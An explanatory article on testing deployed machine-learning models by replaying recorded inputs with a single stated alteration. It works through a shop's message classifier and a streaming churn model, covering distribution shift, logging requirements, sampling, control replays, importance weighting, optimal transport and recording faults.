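# Testing a deployed model by replaying altered real inputs

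## What it means to replay an altered real input

Replaying altered inputs tests a machine-learning model already in use by taking inputs it has really received, changing each one in a single stated way, running the changed versions through the same model and comparing each result with the result on the unchanged input. Teams do this when they expect their inputs to change, or notice them changing, and want to estimate the effect before they can measure it in the usual way. The closest published method is in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which takes a change observed in a running system and reproduces it on older data with known true outcomes. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to medical images, using image-generating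 software to redraw an X-ray as if another type of scanner had taken it, while largely keeping the patient's anatomy.

A machine-learning model is a function that a training algorithm has fitted to data. It is deployed once it works on live data and its outputs affect users, other software or an organisation's decisions. This definition of deployment follows *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources. The model is usually a small part of the deployed system, which also includes the programs that collect and prepare the inputs, the application that uses the outputs and the people who act on them. Somebody chooses and cleans the data during development, but after deployment the data arrive live, often before anyone has checked them, and the model's outputs can influence its later inputs, as Freiesleben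 and Grote (2023) point out in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical study of robustness.

Suppose an online shop uses a classifier (a model that puts each input into one of a fixed set of categories) to route the text of every customer-support message to one of four departments: billing, deliveries, returns or technical help. The shop trained it on two years of messages, most of them typed at a computer, each labelled with the department that eventually dealt with it. The shop is about to release a phone app, and the manager responsible for the classifier expects a growing share of short messages typed on phones. A customer who at a computer would write that the shop charged her card twice for the kettle she ordered on 3 May, and ask for one payment back, might type "charged twice pls refund" on her phone. The manager wants to know whether the classifier will still send messages to the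 right department.

### Distribution shift and robustness

She expects a distribution shift. The distribution of a model's data is, loosely, how often each kind of input occurs and how often it goes with each correct answer. A shift is a difference between two such distributions, typically between the training data and the data the model receives later. Leest and colleagues compare a recent batch of live data with a reference batch, which can come from the training data or from an earlier period when the model worked acceptably. The second option suits a model that has been in use for some years.

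The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) follows the usual division into covariate, label and concept shift, which can be defined in terms of the input x and the correct answer y. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs p(x) changes, but the relation p(y|x) between an input and its correct answer does not. For example, there may be more short messages, but any given text belongs in the same department as before. Under label shift, the mix of answers p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not, as when a courier strike brings many more delivery complaints that read like the old ones. Under concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. If the shop moves refunds from billing to returns, the same refund request now belongs in a different department.

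The owner's forecast looks like covariate shift, but whether it is depends on her customers. Suppose that "it's not working" nearly always came from somebody with a broken kettle when typed at a desk, but mostly comes from somebody stuck on the app's payment page when typed on a phone. Then p(y|x) has changed too, and a plot of message lengths would not show it. Leest and colleagues also distinguish a population change (other customers, or customers with other problems) from a recording change (the same facts, captured differently).

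Robustness is the property the owner hopes her classifier has. Freiesleben and Grote complain, with reason, that researchers use the word for many things and often leave it vague. Their remedy is to require four specifications. There is a target, the thing that should stay stable; a modifier, the thing that changes; a domain, the range of changes under consideration; and a tolerance, the amount of movement in the target that one will accept. In symbols, the target T is robust if

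d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every change m in the domain,

where Tₘ is the target after somebody has made the change m, d measures the distance between the two and α is the tolerance. For the shop, the target might be the department the classifier picks, the modifier the wording of the message, and the domain every shortening to between four and fifteen words that keeps the request. The tolerance might be zero for a single message, or a fall of two percentage points for accuracy overall.

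Robustness in this sense is relative to the model's initial performance. A classifier that sent every message to billing would be perfectly robust to shortening the messages, but it would be useless. Freiesleben and Grote therefore hold that the analysis only makes sense for a model that already performs well without any shift.

### Why the team cannot simply watch accuracy

After release, the app's accuracy is the share of messages it sends to the right department. Measuring it requires the true outcomes, which tend to come late. Leest and colleagues give the standard examples: a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a reversed payment; a subscription service learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity; a lender sees a default months after granting the loan. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*,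 calls the interval between a decision and its true outcome the blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last months or years for insurance claims and clinical predictions.

Some outcomes never arrive. Fifteen of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed report trouble with missing or late outcomes, and one cause they list is corrective action. When a bank blocks a payment because a model flagged it, for example, nobody finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. The shop has milder versions of this problem. It learns which department was right only when somebody closes the case, perhaps after two rounds of forwarding, and it never finds out when a customer gives up. When a returns agent answers a misrouted billing question herself, the record makes the classifier appear to have been right.

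Meanwhile, the classifier still returns one of the four departments for every message, promptly and without raising an error. Naveed and colleagues call this silent failure because the software runs normally while its answers get worse.

Many teams therefore monitor the inputs instead and raise an alarm when, for example, message length drifts from its old pattern. This is a weak substitute. Solozobov notes that some shifts do no harm, while a harmful change in p(y|x) can leave the inputs looking exactly as before; fraudsters, for instance, try to keep their payments statistically similar to honest ones. The size of a shift also doesn't determine how much it matters. Leest and colleagues observe that a failed lookup that blanks a whole group of columns may do a model little harm, while a short delay in refreshing some other input may do a lot.

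Another substitute is the model's own confidence. Some monitoring software estimates accuracy from the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. This works as long as the probabilities match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the messages given an 80% chance of belonging to billing do belong there. Solozobov objects that a change in p(y|x) breaks this match. The estimate is then usually too high when the team most needs it to be right.

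### The test, and the tests it resembles

The owner can also use last spring's messages, whose outcomes are already known. Each message, together with everything the shop recorded about it, is a case, and the cases with known outcomes are her reference data. She first states the change she wants to test, called the specified shift. Here, that means shortening a message to the length and style of phone typing while keeping the request. She makes an altered copy of each case, decides which department the classifier should choose for it, and replays both versions, meaning she runs them through the classifier again. She then compares the two results for each case, and calls the case a flip if the classifier picks a different department for the copy than for the original. She still has to judge whether the result will hold when real customers type on their phones.

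The owner could skip the editing and compare the classifier's results on the short and long messages already in the archive. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a stratified evaluation, in which one splits an existing test set by some feature and scores each part. It takes little work and uses only genuine messages. But the short messages came from different people with different problems than the long ones. If most of the short ones ask where a parcel is, the classifier may do very well on them, and the owner would learn something about parcel questions but very little about the effect of length. An altered copy keeps the original's customer and problem, so a difference between the two results is much easier to trace to the edit.

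The test also differs from the ordinary held-out test, in which developers set aside a random part of their data before deployment, train the model on the rest and score it on the part it has not seen. D'Amour and colleagues describe the score as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the same distribution. It does not cover phone messages if they come from a different distribution. A good held-out score also does not show how the classifier handles them, because one training procedure can produce many models that have nearly equal held-out scores but behave quite differently on other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues call such a procedure underspecified. The owner may well reuse the held-out messages as her originals, but she also edits them and compares the classifier's outputs on the two versions.

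An adversarial attacker also edits a real input, but he searches for the smallest change that makes the model give a different answer, that is, the input x′ that minimises the distance d(x′, x) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f is the model. The owner of the classifier chooses her edit beforehand, from what she expects of phone users, and accepts whatever answer the classifier gives. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, explain why the attacker's result is a poor guide to accidental changes such as noise or measurement error. For those, the quantity of interest is the probability that the answer changes, given how likely each disturbance is. This probability can be the same for two inputs even if one is much closer to a failure, because the nearby failure may be very rare. A search might find that a stray bracket sends one complaint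 about a kettle to technical help. That is useful to know if somebody wants to abuse the system, but nearly irrelevant to the release of the app. Conversely, a classifier that copes with ordinary phone typing may still be easy to fool on purpose.

The strongest alternative to replay is the live A/B test. In the procedure Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) describe in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, a company splits its users at random between two versions of a product, keeps each user on the same version, runs both versions over the same period, and compares the average of some measure between the two groups. The shop could give the app to a random half of its customers and see how often each half's messages reach the right department. This would capture what people actually do with the app, including things the owner never thought of. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on evaluating a job-search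 service, draws a similar contrast between offline evaluation, which has to simulate data from a historical snapshot, and online experiments, which supply real traffic.

An A/B test requires an app that already exists, exposes real customers to any misrouting, and doesn't make outcomes arrive any sooner. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend having at least thousands of users and running the test for a week or more. They also give an example of a change that can't be tested by experiment at all, the purchase of one company by another. An A/B test compares different people and relies on random assignment to even out the differences between them, whereas a replay test compares each case with an altered version of itself.

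A related method replays real inputs without altering them. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and having a new model write one in its place. The shop instead keeps the same model and changes the input. Both methods rely on past traffic, which OpenAI warns may not match how people behave after a major product change, a new tool or a world event.

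### Three questions

"Will the classifier cope with phone messages?" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs.

The owner may want to know whether the classifier's answer to a single message changes when the message gets shorter. She checks whether f(a(xᵢ)) equals f(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the original message and a(xᵢ) is its altered copy. She does not need to know the outcome to do this. D'Amour and colleagues call tests at this level contrastive evaluations, and in Freiesleben and Grote's terms the target is the prediction.

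Or she may be asking about the average: how much do results change over all the recorded cases? Let s be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, yᵢ the correct department for the original and yᵢ′ the correct department for the copy. Over n cases the change in accuracy is

(1/n) Σ [ s(f(a(xᵢ)), yᵢ′) − s(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ].

The change in accuracy can be zero even when many individual answers change. If shortening the messages turns six right answers out of a hundred into wrong ones and six wrong ones into right ones, accuracy stays the same, but twelve customers' messages are sent to a different place.

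Most likely, though, the owner wants to forecast how well the classifier will do once the app is out. The target is then the model's average performance in deployment, over messages that nobody has written yet. D'Amour and colleagues show how to build a shifted distribution by transforming every input and keeping its correct answer. The owner's altered copies are a sample from a distribution built in much the same way, but next year's messages may not follow that distribution.

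She can measure the single-case change and the average change directly by running the classifier on both versions and, for the average, scoring the answers against the correct departments. The forecast also depends on the recurrence assumption, which is that the same cases would arise after the shift, identical except for the stated change. If the app also attracts customers who never wrote in before, with questions that last spring's customers never had, her average will still be right for last spring's cases but may be badly off for next year's.

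## Recording the cases and replaying them unchanged

The owner of the shop's classifier wants to rerun last spring's messages. If the classifier reads only the text of a message, she needs that text exactly as the classifier received it, the version of the classifier then in use, and the department that turned out to be right. But the classifier may also use the customer's number of open orders. If the shop stored only the message and the chosen department, she has to look that number up now, and the classifier gets a complaint from May with an order count from December. A field such as "refunds this year" would be worse, because it might now include the refund the customer was asking for and so reveal the right answer.

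She therefore needs each value as the classifier read it and the time the shop last updated it, because the value may already have been stale. If the shop refreshed the order count overnight and the customer wrote at noon, the input to replay is the overnight count, even if it was wrong by noon.

Many systems log their answers well but their inputs poorly. From the answers, the owner can count how many messages went to returns each week and notice a jump. But she can't replay a shortened version of a message if the shop didn't keep the original.

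### Inputs that software assembles

Replaying a case unchanged is harder with large language models, because software assembles their input anew for each call and often discards it afterwards. The input may combine the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, passages from a document store and the results of tool calls (requests the model makes to other programs, such as a search of the order database). In the blog post *Counterfactual Logging*, the engineer Pan describes a team that replays last month's requests on a newer model and gets baffling scores on those that involve tools. The logs hold the old model's replies in full but only a one-line summary of what each tool returned, so the new model is answering a different request.

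Following Pan's list, a team that wants to rerun such a call has to store:

- the complete text sent to the model, after the software has filled in every template
- the tool results, both as the tool returned them and as the software shortened them
- the retrieved passages, or a pointer to the exact version of each one
- the settings, including defaults that nobody typed in, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words
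- the exact model version, and where the call came in a longer run

Pan suggests storing retrieved passages as identifiers with a hash, a fingerprint computed from the content. A hash shows whether a passage has been edited, but the team can't recover the old wording from it, so it must keep the old versions too. Pan also insists on storing the original tool results, because a later model may have room for the full text. For a replay on the same model, the shortened version matters more because that is what the model read. But if the specified shift changes something before the shortening step, such as the format of the order database, the team needs the original to redo the shortening.

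The auditing software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) stores both the model name a researcher requested and the name the provider reported, because the model behind a requested name may change.

With continuous input, someone also has to decide where a case ends. Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro (2025), in *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz*, built an assistant that follows an engineer's screen and speech during a design task, asks questions and makes suggestions. They had recordings of 15 sessions from an earlier study and stored every utterance and video frame with its time code, so that a script could rebuild a session up to any chosen moment and have the model write a message from there.

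At first they put these messages in a table next to those a human helper had sent. The messages read well, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they would have been timely or redundant. So they built a video player in which a designer can stop a recording anywhere, edit the assistant's instructions and rerun that moment, and they later released a version as an open-source toolkit. The designer changes the instructions and not the user's input, but the method needs the same kind of record as tests that alter the input. With the player, the researchers soon found that when they asked the model for suggestions, it always gave design advice and never help with the software, so they split one long prompt into three. The engineers in the recordings don't react to what the new assistant offers. A designer who picks moments by hand can find faults this way but won't learn how common they are.

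### Choosing the cases

To learn how common a fault is, the owner should draw a uniform sample, in which every recorded message has the same chance of selection. The fault's rate in the sample estimates its rate in last spring's traffic. But the sample may contain too few messages from a rare group to reveal a fault there. Suppose 2% of messages concern gift cards, and the classifier misroutes 10% of those and 2% of everything else. A uniform sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 gift-card messages, and there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that the classifier routes all 20 correctly.

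She could draw 500 gift-card messages and 500 others instead, which would give her a much better estimate for gift cards. Pooling the two halves would then suggest that the classifier misroutes 6% of messages, when the true figure is 2.2%. To get an overall figure, she has to weight each group by its share of real traffic:

overall rate = Σ W_g r_g,

where W_g is group g's share of the traffic and r_g the error rate in the sample from that group. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how to label grievances in text, applies the same rule. It takes overall rates only from a uniform draw or from a reweighted sample, on the ground that a score pooled over an arbitrary mixture estimates nothing well defined.

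The third choice is past failures. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, turn recorded failures of AI agents (models that act through tools) into tests that run whenever somebody changes the agent's code. These tests check only whether a known failure has come back. Chawla and Koul made 192 small deliberate changes to their repaired code, and no test built from their recordings could detect 110 of them. Each recording covers one input, and in these 110 cases the recorded input either never reached the changed line or led to the same decision anyway.

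Past failures are also a poor basis for estimating the harm from a shift. If the classifier got every original wrong, shortening the messages can't lower its accuracy. The set becomes useful once the shop has retrained the classifier and it gets the originals right. The owner can then check whether it also gets the shortened messages right.

However she draws the sample, she can use only cases that the shop is allowed to keep and reuse. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on OpenAI's deployment simulation, the researchers used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow the company to use their data for improving models. They left out temporary chats, employees' conversations and business traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and the programming interface, and removed identifying information from the rest.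 They also dropped conversations with attached files, for technical reasons, and they acknowledge that their estimates best represent the conversations that remained. For a separate test on coding agents, they sampled only from runs for which they had the full state of the code, so missing records also limited which cases they could use. If the shop has business customers whose contracts forbid reuse, and those customers write mostly about invoices, even a uniform sample of the remaining messages will contain too few billing questions.

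Removing personal data can also change the case. Chawla and Koul strip out secrets before storing anything, but keep the structure their tests check. That is sensible, but if the shop replaces a customer's name and order number with placeholders, the replay will give the classifier a message it never received.

### What a clean result is worth

Some failures are rare and serious, such as sending a report of a burning kettle to billing. Suppose the owner replays n cases and finds no such failure. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

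(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 clean cases the bound is 0.3%. If the shop gets 50,000 messages a year, she still can't rule out about 150 such failures a year. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this old statistical rule to safety tests of AI models. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set of harmful requests, leaves a bound of 0.57%; with 2,100 prompts it is 0.14%.

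The same formula gives the chance of seeing a failure at least once. If a failure occurs once in ten million cases, a sample of one million has a chance of 1 − e^(−0.1), or roughly 10%, of containing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30 million cases. Williams and colleagues use this example to show the limit of their method, and OpenAI puts the method's practical lower limit at about one in 200,000 messages.

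Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change the view of somebody choosing between two failure rates. The test becomes nearly useless for this purpose when failures are rare. If the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 favours the lower by about 14 to 1. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it favours the lower by only 1.3 to 1, so a person who began undecided would still give the higher rate a 44% chance.

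These bounds hold only if somebody recognises every failure. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed only that they would notice a kind that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten such kinds, they could expect to detect rates down to about one in 35,000, whereas 3/n would have given one in 233,000.

The recorded cases may also not be independent. A thousand messages from forty persistent customers contain much less information than a thousand from different people, and running one message a thousand times tests only that message. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results published by AI developers and finds that one result counted repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each.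 A "0%" reported without a count may be a rounded figure.

Better sampling helps if the tester knows which cases are likely to fail. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate how often a model will produce a rare harmful output by devoting more computation to partial replies that seem to be heading towards one. This addresses chance in the model's replies, but it won't help if the sample contains no message about a burning kettle. Williams and colleagues propose sampling more heavily from conversations likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, though they concede that this would still miss failures that only a new product feature triggers.

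### The control replay

Before altering any cases, the owner should run them unchanged through the same model and compare the answers with the log. This control replay has to call the model again, but some recording software replays a case by reading back the stored answers. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that files each reply under a hash of the entire request. It returns the stored reply when a new request matches and calls the model only when somebody has edited the prompt. That is useful for debugging but not as a control, since the stored answers will match the log even if the model has changed. It also spoils the paired comparison, because the original's answer would date from last spring and the altered copy's from today, so a flip could come from the edit or from anything else that changed in between.

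Chawla and Koul's experiments show why a replay test has to run some steps live. In one of their six incidents, an agent acting on a request worth about $1,000 sold 1,000 shares for about $190,000. A test that read every step from the record failed both the faulty code and the repaired code because it ran neither. Their alternative, cut-point replay, reads some steps from the record and runs the others live, so the repaired tool receives the original order and blocks it.

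If a classifier involves no chance, a control replay on a complete record should reproduce every logged answer. A mismatch may mean that the shop failed to store an input, looked one up at the wrong time, updated the classifier or changed the program that cleans the text. With language models, the control will differ somewhat from the log even without such faults. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that identical prompts and settings can produce different outputs, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, doesn't guarantee the same output. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, treats running a prompt a month later as a new experiment because providers' models drift.

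Running the control twice helps to separate chance from the other causes. Suppose the two controls agree with each other on 95% of a uniform sample but with the log on only 80%. Chance alone should produce about the same disagreement in both comparisons, so something else must differ between the live system and the replay. Past failures need more care because the owner selected them for having failed. If a model fails on such a message one time in ten, it will probably pass on replay even though nothing has changed.

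Williams and colleagues ran this kind of control on a whole deployment. They replayed a model's own conversations on the same model and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in live use. The rates differed, and they suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, a difference they have since corrected. A tester who can't close such a gap can still compare altered copies with the control, but the result applies to the replay software and may not apply to the deployed system.

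In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (November 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues built their study around the control to test whether the wording of a message changes how language models treat the speaker. Their cases are games of Werewolf, in which seven players, all run by one language model, try to work out which two of them are secretly werewolves. The researchers ran 30 games once and saved a checkpoint at the start of each day, containing the state of the game and the public conversation so far. From each checkpoint they replayed the day's discussion, vote and night moves with one player's speeches reworded. They did this for each living player in turn, which gave 289 combinations of player and day.

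For every combination, they also ran the control twice, with nothing reworded. Replays reused the same stored model replies up to the chosen player's first reworded speech, and the model generated everything new from that point. If that player spoke fifth, the first four speeches were identical in every version, so chance differences in those speeches could not be mistaken for an effect of the wording. The two experiments, one on vocabulary and sentence structure and one on politeness, took 4,335 replays and cost about $195.

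In the controls, which replayed the game without changing a word, 14% of the other players' votes differed from the original game in the first experiment and 16% in the second. Without the controls, a reader could easily have attributed those differences to the rewording. The largest effect of wording on votes was about 4 percentage points, and it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Recording was easier for Li and colleagues than it is for the shop, because every player was a language model and the game software could save everything needed to resume play.

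## Finding out what changed: the population or the records

The shop's manager knows what will change because the shop is about to release an app. More often, a team notices that its inputs have already changed and has to find out why. Until it knows, it can't specify a shift to reproduce, because the same change in the data may call for different altered copies depending on the cause.

Leest and colleagues describe a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers won't renew. One of the model's inputs is how much each subscriber has listened lately, and recorded listening has dropped. Subscribers may really be listening less, which is a population change. Or the join that looks up each subscriber's listening in another table may have started to fail, filling in zero whenever it finds nothing, which is a recording change (a "materialization change" in the paper). A chart of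 the listening column can look the same in both cases.

The two explanations call for different tests. If subscribers really are listening less, the service should test the model on a population with more light listeners, and its earlier cases already include some. If the join is failing, the subscribers haven't changed, and the service should test what the model predicts for a keen listener whose record shows zero listening. A subscriber who has stopped listening is quite likely to leave, but a failed lookup doesn't make a subscriber more likely to leave.

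### Weighting old cases and pairing them with new ones

Two existing methods estimate a model's present performance from reference data and a new batch without outcomes. Importance weighting keeps the old cases and makes each count for more or less, according to how common its kind of input has become:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

The estimate is the weighted average of the model's scores on the old cases:

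(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) s(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

If 10% of subscribers used to have no recorded listening and 40% have none now, each subscriber in the old data with no recorded listening gets a weight of 4, and each of the others gets a weight of 2/3.

With dozens of columns, nobody can read these frequencies off a chart. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, describe the usual way round this. One pools the old and new rows and trains a second classifier to tell them apart. If h(x) is the probability it gives that row x is new, then

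w(x) ≈ (n_old / n_new) · h(x) / (1 − h(x)).

With batches of equal size, a row that looks 80% likely to be new gets a weight of 4.

Multiplying p_old(x) p(y|x) by the weight gives p_new(x) p(y|x), which is the new distribution as long as p(y|x) hasn't changed. The old data must also contain every kind of case that occurs in the new. Chen and colleagues show how this second condition can fail, using a column that is unrelated to the model's errors but is always positive before the shift and always negative after it. Every old row then gets a weight of zero, so the estimate is zero too. They instead weight on a few yes/no features that the user expects to have shifted, such as whether a product review contains the word "not". Where these features captured the whole shift, the estimate's error was up to three times smaller than with ordinary weighting.

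Optimal transport keeps the new cases and borrows outcomes for them from the old ones. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, first set a cost c for pairing an old row with a new one, usually the squared distance between their values. They then look for the pairing π that uses up all rows on both sides at the lowest total cost:

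minimise Σ c(x_old, x_new) π(x_old, x_new).

Each new row takes the known outcome of its closest partner. The model runs on the new row, and the partner's outcome serves as the correct answer.

This works if the shift has changed the rows but not their outcomes. Decker and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of the outcomes differ by at most ε between an old row and its shifted version, the estimated loss (on a scale from 0 to 1) is off by at most 2ε. Dirt on a camera lens meets the condition well, because a smudged photograph of a shoe still shows a shoe. When Decker and colleagues added fog, spatter and similar damage to images, more than 85% of the borrowed labels were correct for each kind of damage.

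A made-up version of the streaming example shows how far apart the two methods can be. Last year 10% of subscribers had no recorded listening, and 60% of those left, against 5% of everybody else. The model simply predicts that everyone without recorded listening will leave. A common measure for such a model is F1, which rewards it both for being right about the subscribers it flags and for finding those who leave:

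F1 = 2 × (flagged subscribers who left) / (flagged subscribers + subscribers who left).

Last year the model flagged 10 of every 100 subscribers, and 6 of those 10 left. Overall, 10.5 of every 100 subscribers left, so the model's F1 was 2 × 6 / (10 + 10.5), or 0.59. This year 40 of every 100 subscribers have no recorded listening.

Suppose a third of the active subscribers have really stopped listening and now behave like last year's inactive ones. Then 24 of the 40 flagged subscribers will leave, out of 27 leavers in total, and F1 rises to 0.72. If instead the join has failed for a third of subscribers, the same people leave as before, but the 40 flagged subscribers include only 7.5 of the 10.5 leavers, and F1 falls to 0.30.

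| What really happened | True F1 | Weighting estimate | Transport estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of active subscribers stopped listening | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| The join failed for a third of subscribers | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

Weighting counts each of last year's inactive subscribers four times, and 60% of them left. Transport has to pair 30 of this year's 40 inactive rows with subscribers who were active last year, of whom only 5% left. The recorded inputs are identical whether the population or the records changed, so each method gives the same answer in both cases.

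In the example that Leest and colleagues work through, the errors in the estimated F1 follow the same pattern:

| What changed | Weighting | Optimal transport | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| A failed join | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The last column shows how much F1 changed. It changed least in the mixed case, as would happen if the two changes pushed F1 in opposite directions. In that case, a team that ignored the shift would have been closer to the true F1 than a team using either method.

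Better weights would not help with the failed join. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) use the weights to recalibrate the model's predicted probabilities to the new population, then estimate performance from them. Across 959 combinations of model and US census data, their method was more accurate than every earlier method they compared it with. But it too requires p(y|x) to stay the same, and in the made-up example the failed join lowers the share of leavers among subscribers with no recorded listening from 60% to 19%. Białek and colleagues note that estimating performance without outcomes requires some assumption about the shift.

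### Evidence about the cause

A team can choose the right assumption if it knows how the data reached the model, but many teams know this only roughly. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people who build and run machine learning systems, mostly at banks and online retailers. Data faults were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. One team discovered after a few months that a filter was discarding a quarter of its data. Another spent two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in the intake of source data.

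How a shift is spread across customer groups can hint at its cause. When one team's predictions moved, the team checked groups of customers separately and found that every group had changed, some towards more false positives and others towards more false negatives. The team took this as a sign of an internal fault, and in fact a system its data depended on had gone down. A national holiday or a sales campaign would normally affect some groups much more than others. A change in every group doesn't prove there is a fault, though, since a recession can also affect everybody at once.

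Better evidence comes from records of the processing. The software that prepares inputs can store whether each row's lookup succeeded, when it last refreshed a table and which version of a program computed a value. Leest and colleagues compare these records between the reference data and the new batch. If 1% of lookups failed last year and 34% fail now, the team has found a recording change, whatever the listening column looks like. They also compare results for the same source value. If payment-method code 7 used to become "credit card" and now becomes "other", somebody has changed the translation. Much of this information already exists, but a participant in the 2025 focus groups said his team tracked versions but did not automatically match them with sudden shifts in the data.

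A stored flag also matters for the mathematics. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) worked with a regional healthcare provider whose records listed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Public-health data put the true rate for adults in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many patients had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium, and nobody had told the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly without any change in the patients. Until then, a zero in that column can mean either that the patient isn't vaccinated or that nobody recorded the vaccination.

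Zhou and colleagues prove that a flag separating these two meanings restores the condition for weighting. When x includes both the recorded value and the flag, p(y|x) is the same before and after the change, provided that values go missing either at random or depending only on columns that are always complete. Without the flag the condition fails, and the harm to the model's predictions can be arbitrarily large. They construct data on which the best linear model for the old records does worse on the new ones than always guessing the average outcome.

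Even with the flag, weighting won't work if the fault is new. If no join failed last year, no old row carries the flag, so there are no rows to weight up. But the streaming service does have old rows with successful joins and known outcomes, and it can damage copies of them the same way the fault now damages live rows.

### The test on a toy table

Leest and colleagues do this for the recording change and use weighting for the population change. They explain the procedure on a table of five old subscribers and five new ones. In the new batch, three of the five ages are missing, and the software has filled each gap with 33. Three of the five new subscribers live in Germany, against two of the five old ones, and the new subscribers listen less. Here are the old subscribers after both steps:

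| Age | Country | Listening activity | Left? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Netherlands | 21 | no | 0.55 |
| 45 → 33 | Germany | 2 | yes | 1.35 |
| 51 → 33 | Netherlands | 14 | no | 0.70 |
| 27 | Germany | 5 | yes | 1.65 |
| 38 → 33 | Netherlands | 11 | no | 0.75 |

Ages are missing from 60% of the new rows, so the procedure deletes ages from the old rows at random at the same rate. Three subscribers lose their ages, and the live system's gap-filling rule sets all three to 33. Their country, activity and outcome stay as recorded.

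The weights then bring the old subscribers closer to the new population. The two Germans now carry 3.00 of the total weight of 5, matching the 60% share of Germans in the new batch, and average activity falls from 10.6 to 8.1, against 7 among the new subscribers. The weights use only country and activity. They must exclude age because a classifier trained to tell old rows from new would learn that 33 means new and give extra weight to old subscribers who happened to be 33, although the new subscribers are probably no closer to that age than the old ones.

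The last steps are to run the model on the altered rows and score it against the known outcomes:

estimated performance = Σ wᵢ s(f(a(xᵢ)), yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose the model now gets only the 45-year-old German wrong, because it treats her as 33. A plain count gives four right out of five, or 80%. The weighted estimate is 3.65/5, or 73%, because subscribers like her have become more common.

Weighting the old subscribers by country and activity keeps everything else about them the same, including how often people with a given country and activity level cancel. The method therefore depends on the recurrence assumption in this form. The assumption causes the most trouble when the damaged column is the one that records behaviour. If the listening figures are out of date, the team can see from the intact columns that more of its subscribers are now German, but not that Germans are listening less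 than they did.

If each row carries a flag for the fault, the team can partly solve this problem. The listening figures are still good in rows whose join succeeded, so the team can calculate the weights from those rows, with listening included, and apply them to all the reference data. This works only if the intact rows represent everybody. If the join fails mostly for people who signed up last week and whose profiles haven't arrived yet, the intact rows contain too few newcomers and the weights will be wrong.

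### Six recording faults

The method needs a separate recipe for each kind of fault. Leest and colleagues give six.

| Fault | Example | What reveals it | How to reproduce it on an old case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Ages stop arriving for some subscribers | Share of rows flagged as missing | Blank the field, then fill the gap as the live system does |
| Failed join | The lookup in the profile table finds nothing | Share of failed lookups | Blank all the columns from that table together |
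| Stale snapshot | The daily summary of listening isn't refreshed | Age of the summary in use | Put in the values from an older stored summary |
| Event lag | Running totals lack the latest events | Delay between the last processed event and the prediction | Drop the latest events and recompute the totals |
| Changed translation | A payment code now maps to another payment type | Different results from the same source value | Draw a result for that code at the frequencies in the new batch |
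| New program version | A revision changes several billing columns at once | Version recorded with each row | Draw a version at its current share and recompute the columns to match |

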